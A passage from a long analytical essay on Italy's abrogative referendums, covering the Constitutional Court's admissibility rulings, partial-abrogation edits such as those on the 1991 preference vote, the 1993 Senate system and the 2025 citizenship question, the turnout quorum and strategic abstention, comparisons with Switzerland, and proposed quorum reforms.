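*«Quando il mio ultimo giorno verrà»* (Santulli) points out that much of the public thought the vote would be about euthanasia. A euthanasia law would normally set conditions, such as a diagnosis and a procedure for confirming consent, and campaigners have no good way to add these when they can only delete words. *Le incognite del referendum c.d. «sull’eutanasia»* (Razzano, 2021) had already questioned whether the referendum's title matched its content. *Decision-making autonomy of the person in situations of vulnerability* (Cingolani) defends the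 refusal as prudent. This refusal is the easiest of the three to defend, because the referendum would have left a real gap that parliament might not have filled.

The Court rejected the cannabis question partly because of how campaigners had drafted it. One of its deletions was in a paragraph about harder drugs and would have ended the punishment for growing coca and opium poppies, which Italy has agreed by treaty to prohibit.

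The question on judges' liability would have let people harmed by a judge's misconduct sue the judge directly. Under a 1988 law, they normally sue the state instead. The Court objected that the proposed deletions from that law would create a new kind of lawsuit rather than simply repeal a rule.

### One refusal and five approvals in 2025

In June 2024 parliament passed a law on "differentiated autonomy", which set out how regions could take over powers from the national government. Opponents asked for a referendum to repeal all of it. Before reviewing their request, the Constitutional Court ruled on the law itself and struck down large parts of it in December 2024.

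Under that ruling, regions could ask only for specific functions, not for whole policy areas. The ruling also removed the criteria for setting the minimum level of services that people must receive everywhere. Until parliament supplied new criteria, regions could not take over functions that affected people's rights.

The central office at the Court of Cassation decided that enough of the law had survived for a vote, but the Constitutional Court rejected the referendum in January 2025. It found the question's object and purpose unclear, according to its *Inammissibile il referendum sull’autonomia differenziata* (2025). It thought voters would struggle to identify what remained of the law and might then treat the referendum as a vote for or against regional autonomy itself, which the constitution permits and only a constitutional amendment can abolish. Eleven judges decided the case instead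 of fifteen because parliament had not agreed on four appointments, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Autonomy, the Constitutional Court rejects the referendum*.

On the same day the Court admitted five other questions, listed in Centro Diritti Umani's *The Constitutional Court rules on the admissibility of five referenda*. One would have cut the residence requirement for non-EU adults applying for citizenship from ten years to five. The other four concerned unlawful dismissal, compensation for dismissal in small businesses, fixed-term contracts, and liability for accidents suffered by subcontractors' workers.

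*Il giudizio di ammissibilità sui referendum del 2025* (Morrone 2025) compares the Court's refusal of the autonomy question with its approval of the question on unlawful dismissal. The dismissal question would have repealed a 2015 decree that covers workers hired since 7 March 2015 and is part of the labour reform known as the Jobs Act. Parliament and the Court had changed this decree too, through six legislative measures and four judgments. One of the judgments had replaced the decree's automatic compensation formula with an assessment by the judge.

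Repealing the decree would have increased protection for some workers and reduced it for others. The Court still found the question clear, because voters could judge the decree as a whole. The repeal would not have left a gap in the law, because the rules for workers hired earlier were still in force and would have applied to everyone.

Morrone finds the two decisions contradictory. If voters can give an overall verdict on a heavily amended decree, they should be able to do the same for a heavily amended autonomy law. The one real difference is that the amended decree still determined what a dismissed worker could claim, whereas important parts of the autonomy law could no longer operate. This makes the Court's doubts about clarity understandable, but a voter could still have grasped that "yes" meant repealing whatever was left.

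The Court's fear that the vote would be on the constitution itself is less persuasive. As Morrone argues, repeal would have left the constitution's clause on autonomy untouched, and parliament could have passed another law to apply it. The campaigners also didn't cause the lack of clarity, which came from a ruling the Court made after they had submitted their signatures. Santorelli notes that the decision could justify refusing an identical request in future if the law doesn't change.

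### Do the tests protect voters or empower judges?

Complaints about unpredictable rulings are much older than the autonomy case. Azzariti wrote in 2005 of the "manifest uncertainty" of the Court's decisions, and Caruso argues that the Court's shifting categories have marginalized the referendum. Medico (2025), in *Dalla «riserva di sovranità» alla «riserva» della Corte costituzionale?*, goes further and considers the referendum fully controlled by the Court.

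The Court's record amply supports these critics. In 1981 campaigners returned with a much shorter list of criminal offences, concerning opinion, assembly and association. The Court refused to accept the campaigners' intentions as a link between the offences, and found that the list lacked a common principle. In the same round, it found a question on cannabis homogeneous because the campaigners' aim was clear, even though the provisions differed in content and purpose. Guarnier, who describes both cases, considers the worries about unpredictability justified. Livio Paladin, who drafted the 1978 judgment, later criticised the Court for changing its criteria too often on weak grounds.

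Defenders of the tests have good reasons for wanting the Court to go beyond the list in Article 75. Brancati's *Preservare il referendum abrogativo* emphasises that a referendum is above all a choice. The homogeneity test protects that choice by preventing campaigners from attaching an unpopular repeal to a popular one. Some laws also protect people who would be in danger if the law disappeared before parliament replaced it, and the voters who repeal it can't write the replacement.

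These reasons justify having limits, but not applying them so late or so inconsistently. In 1978 the Court said that parliament should have questions checked, preferably before campaigners collect signatures. An earlier check would have spared 1.2 million people from signing for a vote that never took place. Caruso suggests letting the Court split a mixed question into separate ones, which the Court said in 1978 it had no power to do. Another proposal in the books that Giorgilli reviews would delay the repeal of a constitutionally necessary law for much longer than 60 days, to give parliament time to replace it. A delay would not help if parliament still failed to act, so the ban on repealing an entire electoral law would be hard to give up.

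### Why Switzerland manages without this review

No court screens a Swiss optional referendum in this way. Swiss campaigners must challenge an act exactly as parliament passed it and can't combine it with other laws or pick out single words, so they have less opportunity to mislead voters through the choice of text. A "no" vote normally leaves the old law in force, so it doesn't open a gap like the one the Italian judges feared in 2022. Votes on urgent acts, such as the Covid-19 Act, are an exception, because a "no" ends rules that are already in force.

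Swiss voters may still have to accept or reject several separate changes together, a forced choice the Italian Court objected to in 1978. For example, the Swiss Parliament combined separate changes in the War Materiel Act, and no Swiss court could split them into separate questions.

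## How can deleting words create a new rule?

Italian campaigners can ask voters to delete only parts of a law, which lawyers call partial abrogation. The remaining words stay in force, so deleting part of a sentence can change what the rest requires.

The citizenship question of June 2025 worked this way. Article 9 of Italy's 1992 citizenship law lists the groups of foreigners who may apply for citizenship, and says how long each group must first have lived legally in the country. Two of its clauses mattered:

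- Clause (f) requires ten years of residence from citizens of countries outside the European Union.
- Clause (b) requires only five years from adults "adopted by an Italian citizen", provided they complete the five years "after the adoption".

The question proposed deleting all of clause (f) and the two quoted phrases in clause (b), as the Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 11/2025* (2025) sets out. Clause (b) would then have covered any adult foreigner with five years of legal residence. Applicants would still have had to know Italian, and officials could still have turned them down.

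Deleting clause (f) alone would have done the opposite of what campaigners wanted. Most non-EU citizens could never have applied, because no other clause covered them. About 65% of those voting approved the two deletions together, according to Leone's (2025) *La sentenza sull'ammissibilità del "referendum cittadinanza"*, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

### From several preference votes to one

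In the early 1990s Italians used partial abrogation to change how they elected parliament. In elections for the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, voters chose a party's list and could also name the candidates they preferred on it. They had three of these preference votes in constituencies with up to 15 seats, and four in larger ones.

Campaigners said that multiple preferences encouraged fraud. A local party boss could, for example, give each voter a different combination of candidates and check later whether that combination appeared in the count. The campaigners proposed deleting the sentence that set the number of preferences at three or four, and related wording elsewhere in the law.

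Critics objected that the remaining text might remove the limit altogether and let voters name as many candidates as they liked. In *Sentenza 47/1991* (1991), the Corte costituzionale replied that the text would still refer to "the preference", in the singular, which in everyday Italian means one, and it allowed the referendum. In June 1991 about 96% voted "yes", on a turnout of 62.5%, and Italians had a single preference vote at the 1992 election.

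### The Senate's 65% threshold

The same reformers wanted to change elections to the Senate, which had 315 elected seats and 238 constituencies. A candidate could win a constituency outright only with at least 65% of the vote. This almost never happened, so in practice parties won seats within each region in proportion to their votes.

The Corte costituzionale rejected the first version of the Senate question in 1991 because the text left after the deletions would not have made clear which seats to fill by which method. The campaigners then drafted a new version, which the court admitted in 1993 (*Sentenza 32/1993*).

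The main deletion in the new version was the 65% threshold. Under the remaining words, the candidate with the most votes would win each constituency, a system called plurality voting. Plurality voting would fill 238 seats, and parties would share the other 77 proportionally.

If the campaigners had removed only the threshold, those 77 seats could not have been filled. The law excluded from the proportional count every vote cast in a constituency that had already elected its senator. This hardly mattered while such victories were rare, but with a winner in all 238 constituencies, there would have been no votes left to count. The campaigners therefore deleted another short phrase, so that only votes for the winning candidates were excluded.

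In April 1993 about 83% voted "yes", on a turnout of 77%. That August parliament passed new electoral laws for both chambers, with about three-quarters of the seats filled by plurality voting in single-member constituencies and the rest proportionally. The referendum had concerned only the Senate, but parliament gave the Chamber much the same system.

### A choice limited by parliament's words

The three-quarters share came from the number of constituencies in the old Senate law, and nobody had asked Italians whether it was the right one. Campaigners who preferred an even split could not get one by deleting words. In 1991, campaigners could reduce the preference votes to one but not to two, because the text contained only "three", "four" and a singular noun. In 2025, campaigners could ask for five years of residence but not for seven.

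Deleting words from a law differs from simply vetoing it, as a variation on Moser's pollution example shows. Suppose a law sets the strictness of the pollution limit at 80 for factories and 40 for power stations, and the median voter wants 55 for factories. Campaigners can delete words so that the 40 applies to both. The median voter accepts the change because 40 is closer to 55 than 80 is, but would have preferred 55 to either.

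Swiss opponents of an act can only offer voters the law as it was before. Italian campaigners can look for words in the existing text whose deletion would leave a rule they prefer, and put that deletion to a vote. This gives them a small part of parliament's power to set the proposal, although they can only choose from the rules that parliament's earlier wording makes possible.

### When is a deletion a new law?

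The Constitutional Court accepts that any repeal changes the rules people live under. It has adopted the view of the jurist Vezio Crisafulli, quoted by Giupponi, that even a plain repeal is a way of legislating. The Court calls a referendum question "manipulative" if it deletes words to change what the remaining ones mean, and admits such questions unless the editing goes too far.

The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 36/1997* (1997), on advertising on the public broadcaster RAI, explains what "too far" means. The law limited advertisements to 4% of weekly airtime and 12% of any hour. RAI could exceed the hourly limit by up to 2% if it made up the excess in the hour before or after. Campaigners proposed deleting the words between "may not exceed" and "2 per cent", along with the requirement to make up the excess. This would have cut the hourly limit from 12% to 2%, or from just over seven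 minutes to 72 seconds.

The Court found this question clear but refused to allow it. In its view, a deletion may remove an obstacle so that a rule already in the law applies more widely, but it may not join fragments of different rules to make one that is "entirely foreign" to the original text. The 2% had never been a limit on total advertising, so voters would have been approving a rule that parliament had never made. By contrast, the Senate law already contained plurality voting, and the 65% threshold had only kept it from operating.

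The Court's 2020 refusal is harder to justify in these terms. Eight regional councils wanted to extend plurality voting from three-eighths of the seats in parliament to all of them. The Corte costituzionale (2020) accepted that their aim was clear and coherent. But adding single-member seats requires new constituency boundaries, and the Court had refused similar questions in 1995 and 1997 because parliament might never have them drawn.

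To get round this problem, the councils also edited the provision that let the government redraw the boundaries after a cut in the number of members, and the Court considered this edit excessive.

Lupo (2020) writes in *L'ammissibilità dei referendum abrogativi in materia elettorale* that electoral questions must stay within this limit on editing but also leave a working law, which takes a lot of editing.

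### Can the Court draw the line consistently?

In 2017 the Court made its test stricter. Unlawfully dismissed employees could get their jobs back if their employer had more than 15 workers, or more than five if it was a farm business. Campaigners proposed deleting words so that "more than five" would apply to every employer (Corte costituzionale, *Sentenza n. 26*, 2017). The Court refused to allow the referendum because a deletion could extend a general rule but not one made for a special case, and parliament had chosen the lower number for the particular circumstances of farming.

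The three questions below each took a number from one part of a law and used it more widely.

| Question | What the number did before | What it would have done | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising: 2% | Limited the excess over the hourly maximum | Set the hourly maximum | Refused, 1997 |
| Dismissal: five workers | Set the size above which farm businesses had to reinstate people | Set that size for all employers | Refused, 2017 |
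| Citizenship: five years | Set the residence period for adopted adults | Set it for all adult non-EU citizens | Admitted, 2025 |

The advertising question clearly differs from the other two, because the 2% would have acquired a new function. The questions on dismissal and citizenship look much more alike, because in both a number would have kept its function but applied to everyone instead of a small group.

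In the citizenship ruling, the Court noted that parliament already used the five-year period "for the same purposes". That period also applied to stateless people and refugees, and before 1992 it had been the general rule for foreigners. The five-worker threshold had only ever applied to farms, but the Court did not say whether this difference was the reason for the opposite result.

Leone shows that the judges could have argued for either outcome. When parliament debated the citizenship law, the official explanation described the clause on adopted adults as an easier route, with the usual ten years cut to five. On that reading, campaigners were extending a special rule, as they had tried to do with farm businesses. But ten years can also be seen as the exception, because most other groups on the list need five years or less.

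The deletions would also have changed when the five years began. Adopted adults now count only legal residence after the adoption, but they could have counted legal residence before it as well.

Some scholars doubt that the 2017 refusal was right. Cocozza (2017), in *Il quesito referendario sull'art. 18 L. 300/1970 è veramente propositivo?*, questioned both the precedents the Court relied on and its conclusion. Both thresholds were already in the law, and extending one only meant weighing the same interests differently. Massimo Luciani, whom Leone quotes, objected more broadly that almost any edit can look like the extension of an existing principle if one chooses the right viewpoint. Caruso calls the Court's decisions on referendums largely "unprincipled" and thinks they depend partly on which judges are sitting.

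I think the Court could apply the 1997 test fairly consistently by asking whether the remaining words would serve the same purpose as before. That would still exclude the advertising question and allow the one on citizenship. It would also have allowed the question on dismissal, so the Court would have to abandon the stricter 2017 test. Leone suggests that the judges may have been quietly starting to do so in 2025, but they cited the 2017 ruling without rejecting it. Campaigners therefore still can't be sure which test the Court will apply.

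### A way around parliament, or a poor way to make laws?

The case for partial abrogation is strongest for electoral laws, because members of parliament owe their seats to the existing system and so have a personal reason to keep it. Parliament kept the 65% threshold, which dated from 1948, when it reworded the clause in 1992. It took a referendum to bring about a new system. When the Court refused several questions in January 1997, Diego Masi, a politician allied with the reformers, complained that its ruling was "entirely in favour" of party rule (Paolozzi, 1997, *Protestano le destre «Amarezza» nel Pds per i no della Consulta*).

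Critics object that voters pass laws this way without the work that normally goes into them. Government lawyers argued in 1991 that these questions asked people to choose a new system, not just to remove the old one. *Referendum elettorale* (Torretta, 2020) describes the result as a form of "direct popular legislation" that competes with parliament and conflicts with Italy's representative system.

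Members of parliament can amend a draft law after hearing objections, but nobody can correct a referendum question once it is on the ballot. When the Court admitted the Senate question in 1993, it acknowledged that the new system would work unevenly across the regions and cause difficulties when seats fell vacant. Voters had to accept these flaws or keep the 65% threshold.

Voters also had to vote on a list of disconnected phrases. In *Memoria ex art. 33* (2020), opponents of that year's electoral question warned that voters would not understand it. An office at the Court of Cassation reduces this problem by giving each question a title. In 2025 its title included the main fact voters needed, that the residence period would fall from ten years to five, but omitted the change for adopted adults.

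The events of 1993 weaken the critics' case, because parliament still debated and passed full electoral laws within four months of the referendum. The Court had said that parliament could correct the remaining text as long as it didn't restore what voters had repealed. The deletions mainly forced parliament to act and showed it what most voters wanted. The objection is stronger when parliament does nothing, because the edited text then remains the law, with any flaws the campaigners could not avoid.

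Partial abrogation is also unreliable as a remedy, because parliament writes the text that campaigners have to edit. The regional councils argued in 2020, in submissions to the Court reproduced by Regioni.it, that lawmakers could word an electoral law so that no set of deletions would leave a working system. They asked for the repeal of such laws to be delayed until parliament had passed the rules needed to apply it. Parliament had kept the old electoral rules in force during the changeover in 1993. The Court had rejected a similar request in 2012 because it would have let members of parliament who disliked the result postpone it indefinitely.

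## Why can staying at home defeat an Italian referendum?

Italy's turnout quorum requires more than half of all eligible voters to take part, so a question can fail even after the Constitutional Court has admitted it. People who want to keep a law can therefore stay at home instead of voting "no", a tactic political scientists call strategic abstention.

Suppose 1,000 people are eligible to vote. Of these, 400 never vote, 350 want to repeal a law and 250 want to keep it. If everyone with an opinion votes, turnout is 60% and repeal wins by 350 to 250. If the 250 opponents of repeal stay at home, turnout is 35% and the law stands.

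The 250 opponents of repeal don't all have to stay at home to save the law. Repeal needs a turnout of at least 501. If 100 opponents stay away and the other 150 vote "no", turnout is only 500 and repeal fails, even though 350 people voted for it. If one more opponent votes "no", turnout reaches 501 and repeal passes by 350 to 151.

In an electorate of 1,000, abstention can't save the law if 501 people vote for repeal, because they meet the quorum by themselves. If 400 people never vote, reaching 501 would take about 84% of the other 600.

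A law saved by low turnout doesn't get the five years of protection that follow a "no" majority. A question on abolishing the party-list vote in elections to the Chamber of Deputies failed for lack of turnout in April 1999 and was back on the ballot in May 2000.

### Turnout since 1974

The table shows every round of abrogative referendums. The figures up to 2016 come from *Referendum popolari*, the record of national votes from the Interior Ministry's Dipartimento per gli Affari interni e territoriali.

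| Year | Main subjects | Turnout | Quorum met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Divorce | 87.7% | Yes |
| 1978 | Public order, party funding | 81.2% | Yes |
| 1981 | Abortion, life imprisonment | 79.4% | Yes |
| 1985 | Wage indexation | 77.9% | Yes |
| 1987 | Nuclear power, judges' liability | 65.1% | Yes |
| 1990 | Hunting, pesticides | 43% | No |
| 1991 | Preference votes | 62.5% | Yes |
| 1993 | Senate elections, party funding, drugs | 77% | Yes |
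| 1995 | Television, trade unions | 57–58% | Yes |
| 1997 | Hunting, judges, journalists | 30% | No |
| 1999 | Electoral law | 49.6% | No |
| 2000 | Electoral law, dismissal | 32% | No |
| 2003 | Dismissal, power lines | 25.7% | No |
| 2005 | Assisted reproduction | 25.7% | No |
| 2009 | Electoral law | 23–24% | No |
| 2011 | Water, nuclear power | 54.8% | Yes |
| 2016 | Offshore drilling | 32.2% (Italy only) | No |
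| 2022 | Justice system | Just over 20% | No |
| 2025 | Employment, citizenship | 30.6% (Italy only) | No |

According to Poggi's *Quorum e referendum abrogativo* (2025), 39 of the 72 questions before 2025 met the quorum, and voters repealed the law in 23 of those cases. None of the five questions in 2025 met it.

The closest failure was in 1999, when turnout fell about 207,000 votes short of the quorum. More than 21 million people voted for repeal and fewer than 2 million against, so another 207,000 "no" votes would have met the quorum and changed the electoral law.

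In 1993 opponents of a repeal made it valid by voting. About 19.3 million people, or 40% of the electorate, voted to repeal parts of the drugs law, and 15.5 million voted against. If those 15.5 million had stayed at home, turnout on that question would have been about 45%, below the quorum. They probably came for other reasons, because the same ballot included the much more popular question on Senate elections. Poggi observes that Italians who go to the polls usually answer every question, so a popular one can raise turnout on the others above the quorum.

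### The campaigns of 1991 and 2005

Bettino Craxi, the Socialist leader and a former prime minister, told Italians to go to the beach instead of voting in the June 1991 referendum on preference votes. Two days before the vote, l'Unità (1991) reported that he was making more and more of these appeals and that the outcome might depend on a few thousand voters. Turnout was comfortably above the quorum.

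Craxi's campaign failed partly because the parties could not hold their supporters together. *E dalle urne spuntò un nuovo «partito trasversale»* (Ugolini, 1991) describes a "yes" side that included the former Communists, many industrialists, much of the Church and Mario Segni, a Christian Democrat who led the referendum committee. Even some of Craxi's loyal followers were divided. When it poured before the vote, a vice-president of the employers' federation joked that God was at war with Craxi and wanted Italians at the polls instead of the seaside.

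A more disciplined boycott could not have worked. Almost 27 million people, about 57% of the electorate, voted "yes", so the quorum would have been met even if no opponents had voted. The same was true of all four questions in 2011, when "yes" votes came to between 50.9% and 51.8% of the electorate, but in 1999 they came to only 43%.

In 2005 supporters of the law on assisted reproduction also asked people not to vote. Blitz Quotidiano's *Dopo 16 anni torna il quorum* reports that Pope Benedict XVI backed them. Turnout was 25.7%, and between 77% and 89% of those voting wanted to repeal the contested provisions. The Church's campaign may well have kept many Catholics at home, but turnout had been just as low in the 2003 votes on dismissal and power lines, so the low turnout alone doesn't show how much difference the Church made.

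In *On Referendum Voting in Italy*, Uleri (2002) treated not voting as a third choice beside "yes" and "no", and argued that Italian parties had learned to control referendums. The history after 1991 mostly fits his account, except for the 2011 vote, which showed that parties lose control when a subject attracts voters from all sides.

### The referendums of June 2025

The CGIL, Italy's largest trade union federation, promoted the four labour questions of 2025, and the small liberal party +Europa promoted the one on citizenship. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and her right-wing allies opposed the changes and asked people to stay at home rather than vote "no". Ignazio La Russa, the speaker of the Senate, said he would campaign for abstention, and Meloni visited a polling station without casting a vote, according to NHPR's *Low turnout scuttles Italy referendum on citizenship*.

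Turnout was 30.6% among voters living in Italy and 29.9% including those abroad. The labour questions each won 87% to 89% of the vote. italynews.online's *No quorum in referendum yet strong “Yes” vote* gives 88.9% for the question on unlawful dismissal. The citizenship question did worse, with about 35% voting against it. RTÉ's *Low voter turnout thwarts Italian referendum proposals* (2025) put the number of people it would have affected at about 2.5 million.

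These percentages are a poor guide to what Italians as a whole wanted, because most of the government's supporters did not vote. Istituto Cattaneo's *Referendum 2025* (2025) compared polling-station results in ten large cities with those of the 2024 European election. It estimated that in eight of the cities, more than 80% of people who had voted for Meloni's party, Brothers of Italy, abstained on the dismissal question. Among supporters of the main centre-left party, the Democratic Party, estimated abstention was close to zero in nine cities. The method assumes that each party's supporters behaved similarly across each city, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the parties is too large to be an error.

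Many of the "no" votes on citizenship apparently came from opposition supporters. Istituto Cattaneo estimates that 15% to 20% of Democratic voters in the big cities opposed the change, and that supporters of the Five Star Movement, another opposition party, were divided. Five Star's leaders had taken no position on the change.

The boycott was the safer choice for the government. On the dismissal question, "yes" received about as many votes as the governing parties had in the 2022 general election. If all their voters had voted "no", turnout would probably have passed 50%, and the government could have lost a close contest.

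Elly Schlein, the Democratic leader, called the boycott a betrayal of the constitution, which describes voting as a civic duty. But Article 75 of the constitution also makes the result depend on turnout, so people who stay away are using a constitutional rule. Politicians on the left had used the same tactic before. The better objection is that the rule rewards people for avoiding the vote.

### Boycott or lack of interest?

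Italians also vote less in general elections than they used to. Turnout first fell below 90% in 1983 and below 80% in 2013, and it fell to 64% in 2022. So some of the people who stayed at home in 2025 would have done so whatever Meloni had said.

This general decline in turnout makes a boycott much easier. If 90% of the electorate is willing to vote, opponents of repeal have to keep 40% of the electorate at home, or 44% of regular voters. If only 64% is willing to vote, they have to keep just 14% of the electorate at home, or 22% of regular voters. The quorum was fairly easy to meet in the 1970s, but a fairly small party can now use it to block a repeal.

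The number of "no" votes helps separate the two causes. In 1985, 18.4 million people voted against repealing limits on wage indexation. In 1990, no more than about 1.5 million voted against any of the three questions, but there were more "yes" votes than in 1985. A general loss of interest would have reduced both the "yes" and "no" votes. Few Italians may have cared enough about hunting or pesticides to defend the existing laws. But general elections at the time still drew more than 80% of voters, so political apathy can't be the main explanation for the first failure.

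When the question on the party-list vote returned in 2000, "yes" votes fell to 11.6 million, from 21.2 million thirteen months earlier. Strategic abstention can't directly explain this drop, since people who want repeal only hurt their cause by staying home. Some may have changed their minds, but "no" votes rose by only about 600,000. Many others may have concluded that the quorum couldn't be reached and that voting was pointless.

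By 2025 it was hard to tell a boycott from normal low turnout. Istituto Cattaneo calculated that turnout averaged 27.3% in the referendums held between 2000 and 2022, excluding 2011. The boycott clearly kept government supporters at home in 2025, but even with the opposition's large campaign, turnout was only slightly above that average.

### A vote without a quorum

Nine months later Italians voted on a constitutional amendment to separate the careers of judges and prosecutors. Constitutional referendums have no quorum, and more than 27 million people took part, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice*. Turnout was 58.9% in Italy and 55.7% including voters abroad. The amendment failed, with 53.2% voting "no" (Cossiri and Frontoni, 2026, in *Engagement digitale e voto nel referendum costituzionale 2026*).

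This time the government wanted change and the opposition wanted to keep the existing rules, but because there was no quorum, the opposition could not block the change by staying at home. In 30 cities covered by Istituto Cattaneo's *Il referendum sulla magistratura* (2026), almost everyone who had voted for the centre-left in 2022 took part. About 13% of the centre-right's voters abstained, which the institute considers fairly normal. It estimates that the "yes" side would have gained about four percentage points if centre-right voters had turned out as heavily as centre-left ones, which would have made the result extremely close.

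The absence of a quorum doesn't fully explain the high turnout. Cossiri and Frontoni suggest that some Italians ignore ordinary political contests but vote when the constitution is at stake. The 2001 constitutional referendum doesn't fit their explanation well, since it also had no quorum and drew only 34% of voters. The 2026 vote had also become a test of the government, and both sides worked hard to bring people out. The comparison with 2025 is good evidence that leaders stop recommending abstention when it no longer helps them, but only moderate evidence of how much turnout would rise if Italy abolished the quorum.

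### How a quorum can lower turnout

In *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, Herrera and Mattozzi (2010) used a mathematical model to show that a rule meant to ensure high turnout can reduce it. In their model, two parties, one for a reform and one against it, each decide how much to spend on getting their supporters to the polls without knowing how many supporters they have. Every level of support for the reform, from none of the electorate to all of it, is equally likely.

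In their numerical example, winning is worth 4 to each party, and a party that spends *x* brings out a share of its supporters equal to:

1 − *e*^(−*x*)

Each further unit of spending brings out fewer people than the one before. The table shows what the parties do under different quorums.

| Quorum | Status quo party spends | Reform party spends | Expected turnout | Chance of reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
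| None, or below about 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above about 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Without a quorum, each party brings out half its supporters. With a quorum of 40%, the status quo party does better by spending nothing, because every supporter it brings out would help to make the vote valid. The reform party spends more than before but can't make up for its opponent's absence. Expected turnout falls from 50% to 35%, so the quorum normally keeps turnout below 40%, a level it would normally reach without one. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the "quorum paradox".

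A lower quorum can even help the reformers. With a quorum of 25%, the reform party brings out about 62% of its supporters. It wins if those supporters make up more than about 40% of the electorate, since 62% of 40% is roughly 25%. A reform that most people oppose can therefore pass because its opponents stayed home hoping turnout would miss the quorum. Herrera and Mattozzi calculate that the law should set the quorum at only 12% to obtain a turnout of 40% without causing the paradox.

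The last row of the table, where nobody votes, does not resemble Italy. The model produces this result because it assumes that people vote only when a party mobilises them. Herrera and Mattozzi acknowledge that ordinary competition between the parties can continue under a higher quorum if some people vote anyway. The model is more useful for explaining why parties campaign so differently under a quorum than for predicting turnout.

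Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2008), in *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout*, examined all referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in countries that were in the European Union by 2007. They found that a turnout quorum increased abstention by more than ten percentage points. This estimate is less reliable than a comparison of the same country before and after a rule change, because countries with a quorum may also differ from others in ways that affect turnout. But it agrees with the theory and with the lopsided results in Italy.

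Oregon is a more direct example of opponents' votes helping a proposal. From 1997 the state required 50% turnout for local votes on property taxes. Herrera and Mattozzi report that 141 of 1,117 measures failed because of this rule. Half of the 141 would have passed if enough additional people had voted "no" to meet the quorum.

A quorum can also weaken the secrecy of the vote. *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) presents this as one of the problems that emerge from a second model. If nearly all opponents stay at home, anyone seen entering the polling station has probably come to vote "yes". This would matter most in small towns, or to employees whose boss opposed the repeal.

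### The Italian rule in Switzerland

Turnout in Swiss popular votes averaged 49.7% in the five years to early 2024, according to the FSO. Under the Italian quorum, many of these votes would have been invalid even without an organised boycott.

A boycott could also have saved acts that Swiss voters rejected at higher turnouts. When the CO2 Act failed in June 2021 on a turnout of almost 60%, its supporters made up about 29% of the electorate. If a valid rejection had required a turnout above 50%, about a third of these supporters could have saved the act by staying at home. Opponents could have been sure of defeating it only if more than half the electorate had voted against it, which is nearly impossible when only half usually votes.

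A turnout quorum helps whichever side wins when the vote is invalid. In Italy that is always the side defending the existing law, because repeal requires a valid vote. If Switzerland required the same turnout for a challenged act to take effect, the quorum would help the act's opponents instead. They could block the act by collecting 50,000 signatures to force a vote and then staying away from it.

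If Switzerland adopted Italy's quorum, which requires more than half of eligible voters to take part, it would weaken both the referendum vote and the threat of one. Swiss lawmakers now have to take seriously a trade union that could win 55% of the votes on a turnout of 45%, but under the Italian rule they could ignore it.

### Why Italy has a quorum

In January 1947, Costantino Mortati, a law professor in the assembly that wrote Italy's constitution, proposed a much more powerful referendum with no quorum. Other members worried that a small minority could overturn important laws, or laws that parliament had passed by a large majority. Against Mortati's advice, a subcommittee added a quorum of two-fifths of the electorate. The Communist leader Palmiro Togliatti feared that one mass party could use referendums to undo the work of a parliament representing all the parties. The jurist Tomaso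 Perassi later proposed raising the quorum to half, and the assembly agreed.

Poggi, who recounts this debate, still thinks that repealing an act of parliament should require substantial participation. In 2003 about 21% of the electorate voted to repeal the limits on reinstating dismissed workers. If that had been enough, members of parliament elected by many more people would have had reason to object. Low turnout may also mean that most people are content with the law or don't care about it.

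The quorum is harder to reach now because half the electorate is a much larger share of active voters than it was when the assembly chose it. Turnout in the 1948 general election was 92%, so the quorum equalled about 54% of those who voted. In 2022 it equalled 78%. The quorum also doesn't measure whether people care, because someone who stays home to keep the law is counted the same way as someone who is indifferent.

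In the Council of Europe's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), the Venice Commission describes an electorate in which 48% supports a proposal, 5% opposes it and 47% intends to abstain. The 5% can defeat the proposal by staying at home, because turnout then falls below a 50% quorum. The Commission adds that a quorum tempts people to falsify turnout figures, and it advises countries not to have one.

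### What could replace it?

The simplest reform would be to abolish the quorum, as a campaign called Basta Quorum demands. Opponents would then have to vote, as they do in Switzerland. The labour questions of 2025 might not have passed without a quorum, because millions of government supporters would have had a reason to vote against them. However, a small, committed group could still repeal a law that most people hadn't thought about.

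An approval quorum would address that risk by requiring the winning side's votes to equal at least a set share of all eligible voters. With a quorum of 25%, the 350 supporters of repeal in the first example would exceed the 250 votes needed. Their opponents couldn't reduce that number by staying at home, so they would have to vote "no" to save the law. The "yes" votes on hunting in 1990 and the electoral law in 1999, at 38% and 43% of the electorate, would have met this threshold, but those of 2005, at 19–22%, would not have.

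Experts disagree about this remedy. The Venice Commission advises against approval quorums too, except on fundamental constitutional matters. It warns that a high threshold makes change too difficult, and that people who have won a clear majority will feel cheated if the result doesn't count. Italy does almost the reverse of what the Commission recommends, with a quorum for repealing ordinary laws and none for amending the constitution. Herrera and Mattozzi conclude that an approval quorum distorts campaigns in much the same way as a turnout quorum, since a party that expects its opponents to fall short still has little reason to campaign. But *What are the best quorum rules* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which some people voted out of civic duty, and an approval quorum was one of the two best rules tested. A moderate approval quorum therefore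 looks better than Italy's present rule, though it would still leave some reason to keep a campaign quiet.

The jurists Augusto Barbera and Stefano Ceccanti have proposed setting the quorum at half plus one of the number who voted in the last general election. If 600 of the 1,000 people in the example had voted in that election, the quorum would be 301, and the 350 supporters of repeal would meet it on their own. Permanent non-voters would no longer count in favour of the law, and a boycott could defeat a repeal only if it lacked the support of a majority of regular voters. After the 2022 election, the quorum would have been about 32% of the electorate, so the 2025 referendums would still have narrowly failed.

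Italy could also make a boycott harder by holding referendums together with general elections, when most people vote anyway. The 1970 referendum law forbids this. Parliament could change that rule with an ordinary law, whereas changing the quorum requires a constitutional amendment. Parliament once passed an amendment that would have lowered the quorum, as part of a much larger reform that also cut the Senate's powers. Voters rejected the whole package in December 2016, in a referendum that had no quorum. *Was Mattarella worth the trouble* examines why the reform failed.

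## Can parliament avoid the vote or undo its result?

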